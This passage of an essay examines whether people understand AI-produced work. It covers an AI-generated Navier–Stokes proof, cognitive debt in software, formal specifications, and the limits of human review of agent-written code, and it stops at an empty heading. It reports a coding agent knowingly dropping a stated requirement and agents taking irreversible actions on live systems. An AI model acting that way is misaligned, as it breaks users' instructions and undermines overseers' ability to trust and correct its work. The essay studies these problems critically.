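Gamburd's historical claim is too strong, and his own notes contain the exceptions. They include the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The classification takes up some ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors. No single person has read it all, though Gamburd replies that somebody understands each part. That reply doesn't work for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that such a colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but no further. Their proof, which Gamburd himself calls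 "a pure certificate", took up almost 200 terabytes, and only a program has checked it.

Mathematicians have also had understanding without certainty. They used calculus with great skill for more than a century before Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave it a rigorous foundation in the 1820s. Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem convinced its readers for eleven years.

Still, when a proof of a major theorem appeared before 2026, somebody could nearly always explain its strategy, even if a computer had checked the cases. Heule and his colleagues, for example, could explain how they had divided up their search and why it was complete. On 8 September, it was unclear whether anyone could explain OpenAI's proof in comparable detail.

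### The Fields Medallists and a reply

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could seldom do it without finding new ideas that others could learn. It is now a weaker proxy for much the same reason that a working program is weaker evidence that a student understands it.

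One reply is that people can learn from a correct proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Two examples come from earlier in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gamburd reports that mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that enriched the argument. He calls the proof legible, so machine-written proofs can be readable. Liam Price obtained a solution to another Erdős problem with a language model, and two other mathematicians made it readable. Eight people, including Price and Tao, then expanded it into a paper whose main idea also gives a cleaner proof of a different conjecture.

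The reply is right about what people can do with a machine's proof, but the signatories could answer that somebody has to do this work and that it earns less recognition than a first solution. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that universities reward people for filling gaps in understanding after an AI has proved a theorem. He withdrew the idea within hours because mathematicians have no agreed way to judge such work, though they agree very well on whether a proof is correct.

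### What readers have learned since

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had learned little from the manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says, "The paper is not written for humans," and James Maynard of Oxford describes how hard it had been to gain any understanding from it.

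Shortly before the proof, Tao had divided solving a mathematical problem into five stages, which Gamburd lists as generation, verification, exposition, digestion and canonicalization. OpenAI's systems finished the first two in 105 hours. Exposition, which means explaining a proof to people, began within weeks.

Constantin and colleagues asked in September whether the force in OpenAI's construction could be real analytic, a stronger condition than smoothness, and proved that near the singularity it cannot be. A real-analytic function is one that a power series describes near every point, so its values in one small region determine its values everywhere. Smoothness alone allows a function to be zero in one region and rise gently from zero in the next.

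Their argument starts from the fact that OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric about its axis inside the core. If the force were real analytic, the velocity would be too, and the symmetry would extend from the core to the surrounding fluid. They then show that a fully symmetric flow with these rates of growth never becomes infinite. The singularity therefore depends on the pulses, which break the symmetry outside the core. Since a force of zero is also real analytic, switching the force off near the end cannot turn this construction into a singularity without external force.

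Constantin and colleagues state that they haven't verified OpenAI's proof, but they could predict what would happen under a changed condition and explain why, which are two of the tests of understanding. Lean had checked every step without giving such an explanation.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, worked through the construction itself. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren 2026), published in September, presents what they call a readable and accessible version of the first half, with a new simplified model of the vortex core. They claimed no original mathematics. Including the second part, on the pulses, their explanation is more than 280 pages long, compared with the 166 pages it explains.

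By 27 November, Lei and Ren had also found a shorter proof, though it is still well over a hundred pages long. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) removes three stages from the original construction of the surrounding flow. OpenAI's proof corrects the pulses repeatedly, with each round fixing the errors left by the last. Lei and Ren instead state the condition that a finished correction must satisfy and prove that such a correction exists. They also show that the force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

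This simplification is stronger evidence of understanding than a summary would be, because they had to know what each part of the argument was for and which parts they could replace. It isn't conclusive, since AI systems can simplify proofs too. But the distance Gamburd described in September had shrunk considerably by the end of November.

Others have started to borrow from the proof in small ways. For example, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) rewrites an older exact solution of the Navier–Stokes equations in the coordinates of OpenAI's construction, but it does not use the construction's pulses.

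### Gowers's and Sarnak's tests

Gamburd also reports two tests of whether machines are doing the kind of mathematics that people value most. In August 2026, Timothy Gowers observed that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples. He attributed them to wide knowledge and an ability to explore many paths that people would think unpromising. He wanted to see, as a sign of something more, theorems whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

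This test needs human readers and some time. The Navier–Stokes proof is a counterexample, but it is a long construction rather than just a lucky find. The idea of using ripples to supply a vortex's missing momentum is easy to state and seems natural in hindsight, although mathematicians had already used oscillations in a similar way for other fluid problems. Much of the rest seemed less natural, and Lei and Ren found they could do without some of it. The proof has probably passed part of Gowers's test, but people who work on fluids will have to judge the whole.

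Peter Sarnak's test is harsher. He would give a machine no outside data or theory, state a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916, and ask whether it is true. The conjecture concerns the infinite product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ …

Multiplying it out gives x − 24x² + 252x³ and so on. Ramanujan conjectured that, for every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the coefficient is −24 and the limits are about ±90.5. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s using a large body of theory that other mathematicians had built for different purposes. Sarnak expects the machine to fail because it would have to invent such theories itself. If it succeeded without them, he says, people would know that important statements were true without understanding why, and would have to rethink what mathematics is.

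OpenAI's agents didn't take this test, since they could read a stored copy of the internet and had learned from the mathematical literature. Gamburd concludes that their proof is, in Sarnak's terms, derived from human theory. But no human mathematician would pass the test either. Deligne had read other people's work, and Ramanujan couldn't prove the conjecture himself. The test would measure whether a machine can build mathematics from nothing, not whether people can learn from what it builds.

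## How much of a system people need to understand

Mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and programmers rely every day on code they haven't read. A program that lists a library's overdue books depends on an operating system, a database and other software, and its maintainer has probably read none of their code. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Vivek Haldar says he can't build an app while also keeping the compiler, the processor and quantum mechanics in his head. If people already rely on code they don't understand, why should machine-written code worry them?

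Even when a team writes a large program itself, nobody on the team fully understands it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) cites case studies from the 1980s in which no developer understood the whole system. The theory of such a program, in Naur's sense, is spread over many people, so his argument can't require any one of them to understand everything.

One reply to this objection is that a compiler translates a precisely defined language, while an agent has to interpret a request in ordinary words. Another is that somebody usually understands a code library even if its users don't.

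### What a compiler promises

Programmers who move to a higher-level language give up some control, as Alperen Keles points out in an essay on whether language models resemble compilers. Someone who writes in C no longer decides where each instruction goes in the computer's memory. She doesn't need to think about it, because the definition of C specifies what her program will do wherever the instructions go. For example, if she requests a block of memory, she gets either a block at least as large as she requested or a signal that the request failed. She can rely on this without reading the code that allocates the memory, and anyone can test whether it is true.

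English has no such definition. Keles imagines a model that never makes an outright mistake and always produces a sensible version of what a user asked for. A vast number of programs would still be sensible answers to "give me a note-taking app". The model has to choose how to store the notes, how to protect them and what to do when something fails, and the user may not notice a choice until it causes trouble.

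Even a detailed description of a program can leave gaps. Slides from UT Austin describe a program that limits how often people can use a service. Each user has a bucket of tokens that refills over time, and each request uses some tokens. The description doesn't say what should happen if a request needs more tokens than the bucket can hold. One agent treats this as an error, while another returns a decision as it would for any other request. Either is reasonable, but other programs may depend on which one the agent chose.

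Giving several agents the same request and comparing the results often fails to reveal such gaps, as Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. One of their tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "zebra", the answer could be 7.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number every time, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Across three standard sets of tasks, models repeatedly produced the same wrong behaviour in 3%, just over 10% and 32% of cases. With deliberately vague descriptions, the middle figure rose to more than 50%. Some of these failures may be ordinary programming errors rather than misreadings, and the models are no longer the best available. Even so, agreement among five agents doesn't show that a request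 was clear.

### Holding agents to a specification

Telling an agent more precisely what you want works very well for some programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It can compile the core of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried.

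Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents with faulty tests will solve the wrong problem. He had unusually good material, starting with the large test suites other people had already written for C compilers. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he compiled most of its files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler, so any failure had to come from the rest. Few programs have a trusted predecessor that does exactly the same job. Even with this help, new features often broke old ones towards the end, and Carlini is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

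Much shorter specifications can work too. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that Claude Code built a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that this agent then built another one from the same document. A specification that short can't settle every detail, so the model presumably filled the gaps with what it had learned about such programs. Filling gaps this way would work less well for the rules of one particular library.

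Agents also sometimes disregard requirements they have read. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that converts data and tracks the fields it couldn't convert. The agent had to write a function that repaired the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted correctly. It considered changing only the failed fields, which would have met the requirement, but chose a design that could overwrite the correct ones. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of its 69 tests.

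Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5.6-Luna to report where it had decided to handle a requirement differently, and it reported such cases in 61 of 113 tasks. That count includes some where the agent was still undecided, and two AI systems did most of the classifying. Asking the agent to check its plan for mistakes barely helped. But its success rate rose from 44% to 50% when the request for a report appeared to come from the task's authors, who might want to revise their description, and the agent then had to reconsider each choice.

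*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) leaves the agent much less freedom. In its programming language, people write only specifications, and a language model writes the program and proves that the program meets them. The specification for the maximum of a list of whole numbers has two lines. The first requires the result to be in the list, and the second requires every number in the list to be at most the result. For the list 3, 7, 10, only 10 meets both requirements. If the programmer forgot the first line, 11 would also be acceptable, and the system would reject the specification as ambiguous.

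In general, let q(x, o) mean that o is an acceptable output for the input x. For every valid x, the model has to prove that

if q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂,

and that at least one acceptable output exists. A separate program checks the proofs. Under this rule, whoever asked for the maximum of a mixed list would have had to choose between 7.5 and 3 before getting any program at all.

Henniger and colleagues tested the approach on a Sudoku solver, a compression program and a simulated computer. Both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra completed every proof. The three specifications total 317 lines, and people would rarely need to read Claude's almost 8,900 lines of final code and proofs. Claude took 21 hours and would have cost $1,026 at list prices, while GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and would have cost $47. However, the specification determines a program's outputs but not its speed, and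 GPT-6 Astra's solver took 47.8 seconds on hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 0.13 seconds for Claude's.

So a user of Djinnlang can ignore the code for much the same reason a C programmer can ignore her compiler's output. The compiler reply is a good objection to acting on loose requests, but not to using AI as such. But writing everything down takes work. *Position* (2026) proves that once a task is specific enough, it is usually less efficient to describe it in ordinary language than in a formal language. An unambiguous specification can also leave out a rule, such as the one about closure days. Language models drafted the three Djinnlang specifications too, and the researchers had to check them carefully. Somebody still has to understand the specification and the part of the world it describes.

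### Code libraries that nobody maintains

People who use a code library without reading it usually count on its maintainers to understand it, but sometimes there are hardly any maintainers. Ingress NGINX directs outside traffic to programs that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), about half of installations of this kind depended on it, yet for years one or two people had maintained it in their free time. Its retirement in March 2026 ended all repairs, including security fixes. By then, according to the statement, its design problems were too serious for any amount of extra help to keep it going.

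Other people can sometimes take over an abandoned library for a while. In *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on* (2025), Microsoft promised its own customers critical security patches until November 2026. But *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports that most projects that depend on an abandoned library from npm, a large collection of JavaScript libraries, never remove or replace it. *MALTA* (2026) cites a study in which 15% of widely used npm packages became abandoned within six years.

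Programmers measure this risk with the "truck factor", which *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines as the smallest number of developers whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. A machine-written program that nobody has studied has, in effect, a truck factor of zero. The usual way of estimating the number would miss this, because it counts the main authors of at least half the files as experts, and these could include somebody who submitted an agent's code without reading it.

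The library reply is therefore right about most libraries, but not all. Popular libraries also benefit from thousands of users who run the same code and report its faults. A function that an agent wrote for one company may have no users outside that company.

### Storey's three kinds of debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to a loan. A team that releases it saves time at first but loses time later, when the code is hard to change. Programmers call this technical debt. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, adds cognitive debt, which is a team's loss of shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, which is the loss of recorded goals and reasons. The program for overdue books could have all three kinds of debt.

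| Debt | Where it lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The code | The overdue report and the fines each subtract closure days separately |
| Cognitive | The team | Nobody knows that the fines and the report use the same function |
| Intent | Missing records | No document explains why closure days don't count |

The distinction is useful because each kind of debt needs a different repair. An agent could remove the duplicate calculation in a minute, and the team might understand the program no better afterwards. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt while the other two grow. Those two also make each other worse. When nobody writes down the reasons for a decision, newcomers can't learn them, and people who don't know the reasons can't record them for others.

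Researchers also use "cognitive debt" for a loss in individuals. Oertel and colleagues note that an earlier study of 54 people introduced the term to describe what happened when participants wrote essays with AI. Storey is more concerned with teams, where one person's ignorance does little harm if a colleague has the missing knowledge.

Storey's main example is a student team on an entrepreneurship course. The students built their product quickly, but by week 7 or 8 they could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when she met them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

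The diagnosis is plausible, and the case illustrates cognitive debt well, but it doesn't show that AI caused the debt. She doesn't report how much of the code AI had written, or whether the team recovered once somebody worked out the design. She accepts that the code may also have been messy, which would itself make it hard to explain. Student teams also got stuck like this before AI.

Some programmers replied to Storey that good specifications, tests and reviews have always prevented this kind of loss, so cognitive debt is just bad engineering. Storey agrees in principle but argues that AI has changed the incentives, because producing more code has become so easy that even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately for its understanding to keep up.

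### What practitioners report

In October 2026, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues reviewed what people in the software industry had written about cognitive debt (*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*). They searched Google, blogs and other platforms, and also had Claude Fable 5.1 look for sources. They screened the 135 candidates for relevance, scored them on criteria such as expertise and evidence, and kept 76, most of them articles by practitioners. They then extracted short statements about causes, effects and remedies and grouped them into themes.

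The writers blame people's habits, the tools and their employers. Developers accept polished code without thinking it through, especially close to a deadline. Agents produce more than anyone can review properly, and the reasoning behind a change can be lost when the session ends. Because the program works and its tests pass, the debt often stays hidden until somebody has to change the program or deal with a failure. One writer says a ten-minute repair can then become "a four-hour forensic investigation". Others describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, newcomers who take longer to learn it, and dependence on the companies that supply the AI.

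Many of the remedies, such as pair programming, code review and recording the reasons for decisions, are older than AI. Some writers want a "comprehension gate", which blocks a change until somebody can explain it. In one version, an agent quizzes the developer first. Another writer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Tavantzis and colleagues advise managers not to judge individuals by comprehension scores, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

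The review shows what practitioners report, not how common the problem is. People who write about AI may be unusually keen on it or worried by it, and the researchers deliberately didn't count how often each theme appeared. The sources aren't fully independent either, because many responded to Storey's first post, which had made the term popular. More of them appeared in March 2026, just after that post, than in any other month. Storey also co-wrote the review. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

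### The case for borrowing

Haldar objects to the word "debt" because it makes a choice sound like a failure. People take out mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay cash for it. A new company may likewise want to try ten product ideas quickly and understand only the one that customers like. He also points out that programmers have made progress largely by finding details they could safely forget. He thinks people should understand the layer of a system that matters for the decision they face, in as much detail as that decision needs.

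The comparison between cognitive debt and a mortgage works best for prototypes. If a team throws away nine of the ten products, it never has to go back and understand them. The comparison is less comforting for programs that the team keeps, because a team can't look up its cognitive debt the way a borrower can look up her mortgage balance, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Haldar himself accepts that losing the theory of a system is dangerous. He also says that, in most cases, people can't yet discard agents' code and regenerate it from the specification, as they can with a compiler's output.

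Goedecke argues that every mental model leaves something out, and that even programmers who knew every line of their own code knew little about the operating system underneath. He may know what the main parts of a service do and how data moves between them, but not exactly how a part works if he only reviewed its code. He says giving up some detail need not be a disaster.

He is surely right, but it matters which details people give up. In the library example, a programmer can safely forget how *days_out* counts the days, but not which days it counts. Goedecke already has a mental model of the system and decides what to leave out of it, which someone who never had one can't do.

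### How much of the code to read

Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, was coaching junior programmers who found that agents gave them far too much code to read. In *Read Less, Steer More*, he advises them to take more control rather than accept code they haven't understood. If they want to understand every line, they should treat the agent as a very fast typist and make it justify or redo anything that looks odd. He says that people seldom complain about reading code they have just written, and that directing an agent closely has some of the same benefit. He also tells beginners to spend some time reading every edit as it comes in.

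Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, thinks reading generated code line by line has become mostly pointless. He argues on his blog, antirez, that nobody can review 5,000 lines a day and that reading takes time away from testing and new ideas. He finds that models write good individual functions but are weaker on the overall design, so he thinks a programmer should decide on the design, ask the agent how each part works and judge whether that is the right approach.

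He still reads all the generated code that goes into Redis, out of respect for its users, many of whom will open the files and change them by hand. He expects the newest models to find more errors in his latest change than he will, though he gives no figures. If he were free to choose, he would spend the time on testing and on having a model describe the ideas behind each data structure in a design document. Anyone who wanted to change a data structure could read the document and then direct an agent to do it.

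Sanfilippo may well be right that models now find errors better than he does. But people also read code to learn how it works, and he can skip more of this than most because he has known Redis for years. He is unsure whether his advice suits young programmers who can't yet build a mental model, and suggests they write a small database or interpreter themselves. Storey, who is more sceptical about generated documents, warns that a team may collect explanations no member has worked through, and so appear to understand a system it doesn't.

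In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard shows that a developer can deliberately decide to leave code unread, even when security is at stake. He has used a program that analyses computer commands in production for months, and he rarely reviews its code. He emphasises its narrow, detailed task, strong verification and quick feedback, and says most projects lack the properties that make this possible.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Simon Willison (2026) explains that he used to think "vibe coding", in which people accept code without looking at it, was fine for a personal tool whose faults would hurt only its owner, but that software for other people needed a professional's care. As agents improved, he stopped reviewing every line even of the software he releases, without quite deciding to, and he feels guilty about it.

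He finds it helpful to think of agents as other teams in a large company. If another team offered him a service for resizing images, he would read its instructions, and would look at the code only if something went wrong. The comparison still makes him uncomfortable because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose and can't be held to account. He also fears that each success will make him a little less careful until he trusts an agent at the wrong moment.

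An agent's record is useful but limited evidence of its reliability. Suppose an agent has written 100 simple web functions for a developer without a mistake. An agent that failed 3% of the time would manage this about once in 20 attempts. If the developer then used it for 1,000 more functions, he could release about 30 faulty ones. The record would also be weak evidence of how well the agent handles less routine work.

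### When less understanding is enough

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different programs in mind. Suppose, to use invented figures, that learning how a program works takes 10 hours now, or 25 hours in a year, when everyone has forgotten the reasons for its design. If there is a 20% chance that anyone will need to change it, people who wait will spend an average of 5 hours learning it, so it is better to wait. If the chance is above 40%, it is better to learn now.

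The damage from a failure can outweigh all of this. If not understanding the program adds a 2% chance of a fault that does damage worth 1,000 hours of work, the expected loss is 20 hours. Spending 10 hours learning the program would then be worthwhile even if nobody ever changed it, as long as doing so removed most of the risk. The practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues reason similarly. They accept a shallower understanding of prototypes, but think people should keep firm control of logins, payments and the deletion of data.

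How much people need to understand also depends on whether they can undo a mistake. A script that renames copies of photographs needs no study, since the owner can delete the copies and start again. The owner should read the same script carefully if it will overwrite the only originals, even if it will run only once. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) notes that agents from several companies have already taken irreversible actions on live systems.

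Somebody should be able to answer for the design, which requires a theory of the program in Naur's sense. In a large system, several people will each answer for a part. Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes into use. This seems excessive for the colours of a web page, but it seems the minimum for a hospital program that calculates drug doses, because a wrong dose can kill.

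Whether anyone needs to understand a program can also change with its use. A librarian might ask an agent for a program to list overdue books, and a year later the same program might be sending out fines. Nobody needed to understand it at first, but somebody should have learned how it worked before the library started using it to charge people.

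## Reviewing and overseeing work that no person wrote

If anyone learns how the library's program works before it starts charging people, it will often be a reviewer. In a review, a person examines finished work before accepting it. Review is part of oversight, which is people's ability to detect and correct what an AI system does wrong. When an agent wrote the work, the reviewer may be the only person who ever looks at it closely.

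A short argument suggests that she may not see enough:

1. Oversight has to catch faults that nobody anticipated.
2. Catching them takes a mental model of the work.
3. People who review machine-written work often lack such a model.
4. So their approval can become a formality.

Even a careful reviewer can read every line of a change and still have little chance of noticing what is wrong with it.

### Bainbridge's control rooms

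Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in automated industrial plants and aircraft, long before AI systems wrote code. Designers who thought human operators were unreliable tried to remove them from the system. But they left operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate, and also expected them to watch the automatic controls and take over if those failed. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has probably happened, and automation takes away the practice that would keep operators skilled.

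An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who only watches for long enough may lose this skill. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Senior programmers who learned by writing code and now review agents' work are in a similar position.

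Monitoring is itself hard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. Operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking at, or what to look for.

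A code reviewer can reread a finished program, run it or put it aside until tomorrow, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act. But staying alert gets harder as agents improve, because a reviewer who finds a fault in one change out of three hundred has less to hold their attention than one who finds a fault in every third. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

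### What tests, proofs and other agents can catch

The first premise is somewhat too broad, because automatic checks can catch faults that nobody anticipated. A test that no fine is negative will expose any mistake that produces a negative fine on the inputs it tries. Software can run such a test on thousands of random inputs, and a formal proof covers every input. But somebody must first think of the requirement, so automatic checks are weakest where nobody has stated one, as when the library's new book drop changed the reason for leaving closure days out of the fines.

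Tests also suit some requirements better than others. In his lecture slides *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, LaToza lists unit tests as the way developers come to trust that code does the right thing, but he puts only question marks for qualities such as how easy the code is to extend or maintain. Formal verification still requires a person to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

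AI reviewers can notice things that no test covers, and they don't get bored. Somebody still has to decide which of their objections matter and settle questions whose answers aren't in the files, such as what the insurer covers. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose that tests miss 20% of faults and an AI reviewer misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If the code, the tests and the review all rest on the same misreading of the request, as many as 20% could. Bainbridge raised a similar problem when she asked who would notice that an alarm system had stopped working.

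Sometimes it is enough to find and correct a fault after people have accepted the work. If the library overcharges a borrower, she will probably complain and the librarians can refund her. That approach is not good enough for a program that calculates drug doses. The premise is therefore true of work whose faults do serious harm before anyone notices them, and of requirements that nobody has written down.

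### What a reviewer has to know

A study that LaToza cites shows how much a mental model can help. Several developers read the same function in a text editor. An experienced developer said within a minute that it was "just updating a cache", which means refreshing a stored copy of some results. Two less experienced developers spent 10 and 12 minutes reading it. One described it line by line without saying what it was for, and the other said he hadn't seen it change anything. The experienced developer was the only one in a good position to ask whether the cache needed updating at that point, though any of them might have noticed a typo.

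False beliefs about a program also cause faults. In another of LaToza's examples, a developer thought it was redundant for one function to call another, but in several situations the call was needed. Finding out such things can take a long time. The longest investigation he lists, into how a program changed one data structure, took 83 minutes. When developers reported hard-to-answer questions about code, the largest group was about reasons, such as why the code was written this way and whether that was deliberate. A reviewer of human-written code can ask the author these questions.

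However, the second premise is too strong for some faults. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who knew there were faults to find caught two-thirds of them, even in code they had never seen. Those faults were small, and people can catch small faults with a model of just a few lines of code, which they can build while reading. But they need a model of the whole program and its purpose to notice that a correct-looking change to the overdue report leaves the fines wrong.

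### Spinellis's missing gate

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that people need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand can't make progress until they understand it. But an AI agent's change can arrive with its tests already passing, and then nothing forces the reviewer to find out whether she understands it.

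She has to judge that for herself, and people are bad at judging it. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth and the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate themselves because judging how well it is done takes much the same skill as doing it. He infers that junior programmers are the most likely to accept faulty code.

Spinellis also thinks machine-written faults are harder to see. A reviewer can often catch a colleague's mistake by thinking about the problem differently, but a language model writes code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, also leads people to accept bad suggestions, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and to overlook omissions, such as a missing test.

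The missing gate is his most convincing reason, because it follows from how the work is organised and doesn't depend on the quality of the model. The psychological findings come mostly from other activities but probably apply here too. His claim about plausible faults is less certain. He attributes them to models generating probable text, but agents now also run their code and repair what fails. This removes many obvious faults, so the remaining ones may well be harder to see on average, even if there are fewer of them. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues can't settle this, because a person chose and planted the faults.

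*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* supports the third premise with a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not later explain. Nearly all respondents had therefore had these experiences at least once, but the figures do not measure how often. Developers also accept bugs in each other's code. Respondents who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, so careful reading may help, although these respondents may also differ from the others in other ways.

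### How long one day's output takes to read

A reviewer who lacks a mental model of the work can build one by studying it, if she has time. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes asking OpenAI's programming agent to build a design tool from an empty folder. The agent ran for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, or about 1,200 lines an hour.

For the reading rate, Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of 371 and 246 programs written under a method in which developers review their own work. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, and that reviewers at this rate caught more than half of the defects in code. One person would need

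28,800 ÷ 200 = 144 hours

to review the agent's day of work, which is 18 eight-hour days. Even if the agent ran only during an eight-hour working day, its 9,600 lines would take 48 hours, or six days.

CMCrossroads, reporting on a large case study of code reviews, puts the sensible maximum at 400 to 500 lines an hour. Even at 500, the 28,800 lines would take more than seven working days. To finish in one day, the reviewer would have to read 3,600 lines an hour, or one line every second. According to CMCrossroads, anyone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

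This is a rough calculation from a single demonstration. Choi says the result was not ready for production, and an agent that repairs an old program may change only a few dozen lines in a day. The reading rates predate coding agents and may also be too fast, because developers who review their own programs already know what the code is supposed to do. A reviewer doesn't have to give every line the same attention, though. If only a tenth of the code needed careful reading because it handles payments or deletes data, she could read that tenth in about 14 hours, but she would first have to identify it.

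Choi gave the agent a specification and a plan with checks after each stage, and told it to record its decisions as it worked, so that he could leave for hours and still follow what had happened without reading everything. That is a reasonable way to run an experiment, though it relies on the agent's own account of its work. If a company makes one person approve a full day's output by the next evening, the approval will be a formality, however conscientious the person is.

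### Explanations beside the code

If reviewers often lack a mental model of the code, one remedy is to help them build one faster. *Ivie* (2024) describes a tool of the same name, which annotates code as soon as an AI assistant suggests it. For a line that blurs an image, for example, the tool puts a short label under each part to explain what that part controls. For longer suggestions, it puts a note beside each block.

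The researchers tested Ivie with 32 programmers, mostly master's and doctoral students. Each did two five-minute image-editing tasks, one with Ivie and one with a chatbot that could explain code on request. Both tools used the same family of models, and most participants knew little or nothing about the image-editing library. Afterwards they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the main instruction in each task. They got 90.2% right for the Ivie task and 65.0% for the chatbot task. They also answered faster for the Ivie task. Guessing alone would average 50%, so the scores are about what we would expect if participants knew 80% and 30% of the answers and guessed the rest.

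This is a large difference between two ways of presenting an explanation. But the questions only tested whether people knew what the parts of one instruction meant, which was the information in the labels. Nobody had to find a fault or judge a design. Someone could learn what every part of *days_out* does and still not know whether the insurer should use it.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (November 2026), White, Rose and colleagues studied how much effort AI explanations take. Twenty students read six pieces of Java code of roughly 30 to 70 lines each, and could consult the AI model Gemini for three of them. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button whenever they felt it. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking more of a student's attention.

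Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI, although the students didn't rate the work as any harder. Reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the quiz after each reading, when the AI was no longer available. Comprehension scores were nearly the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. About half the quizzes earned full marks, so the test could easily have missed a benefit on harder code.

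The extra effort isn't necessarily wasted, because a student who checks an explanation against the code is doing what a reviewer should do. But about a quarter of the students described using the explanations in place of the code, and one said this had made them miss "a lot of vital information". The two experiments are compatible. Ivie supplied facts about a library that people didn't know, while White and colleagues used only Java features the students had already covered, so an explanation had less to add.

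Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension*, reviewed 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI assistants often gave inaccurate or unclear explanations. Newer models do better, but even a good one may describe what a function's name suggests instead of what its code does. A reviewer could then read that a function skips closure days when it doesn't.

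### The Explanation Gate

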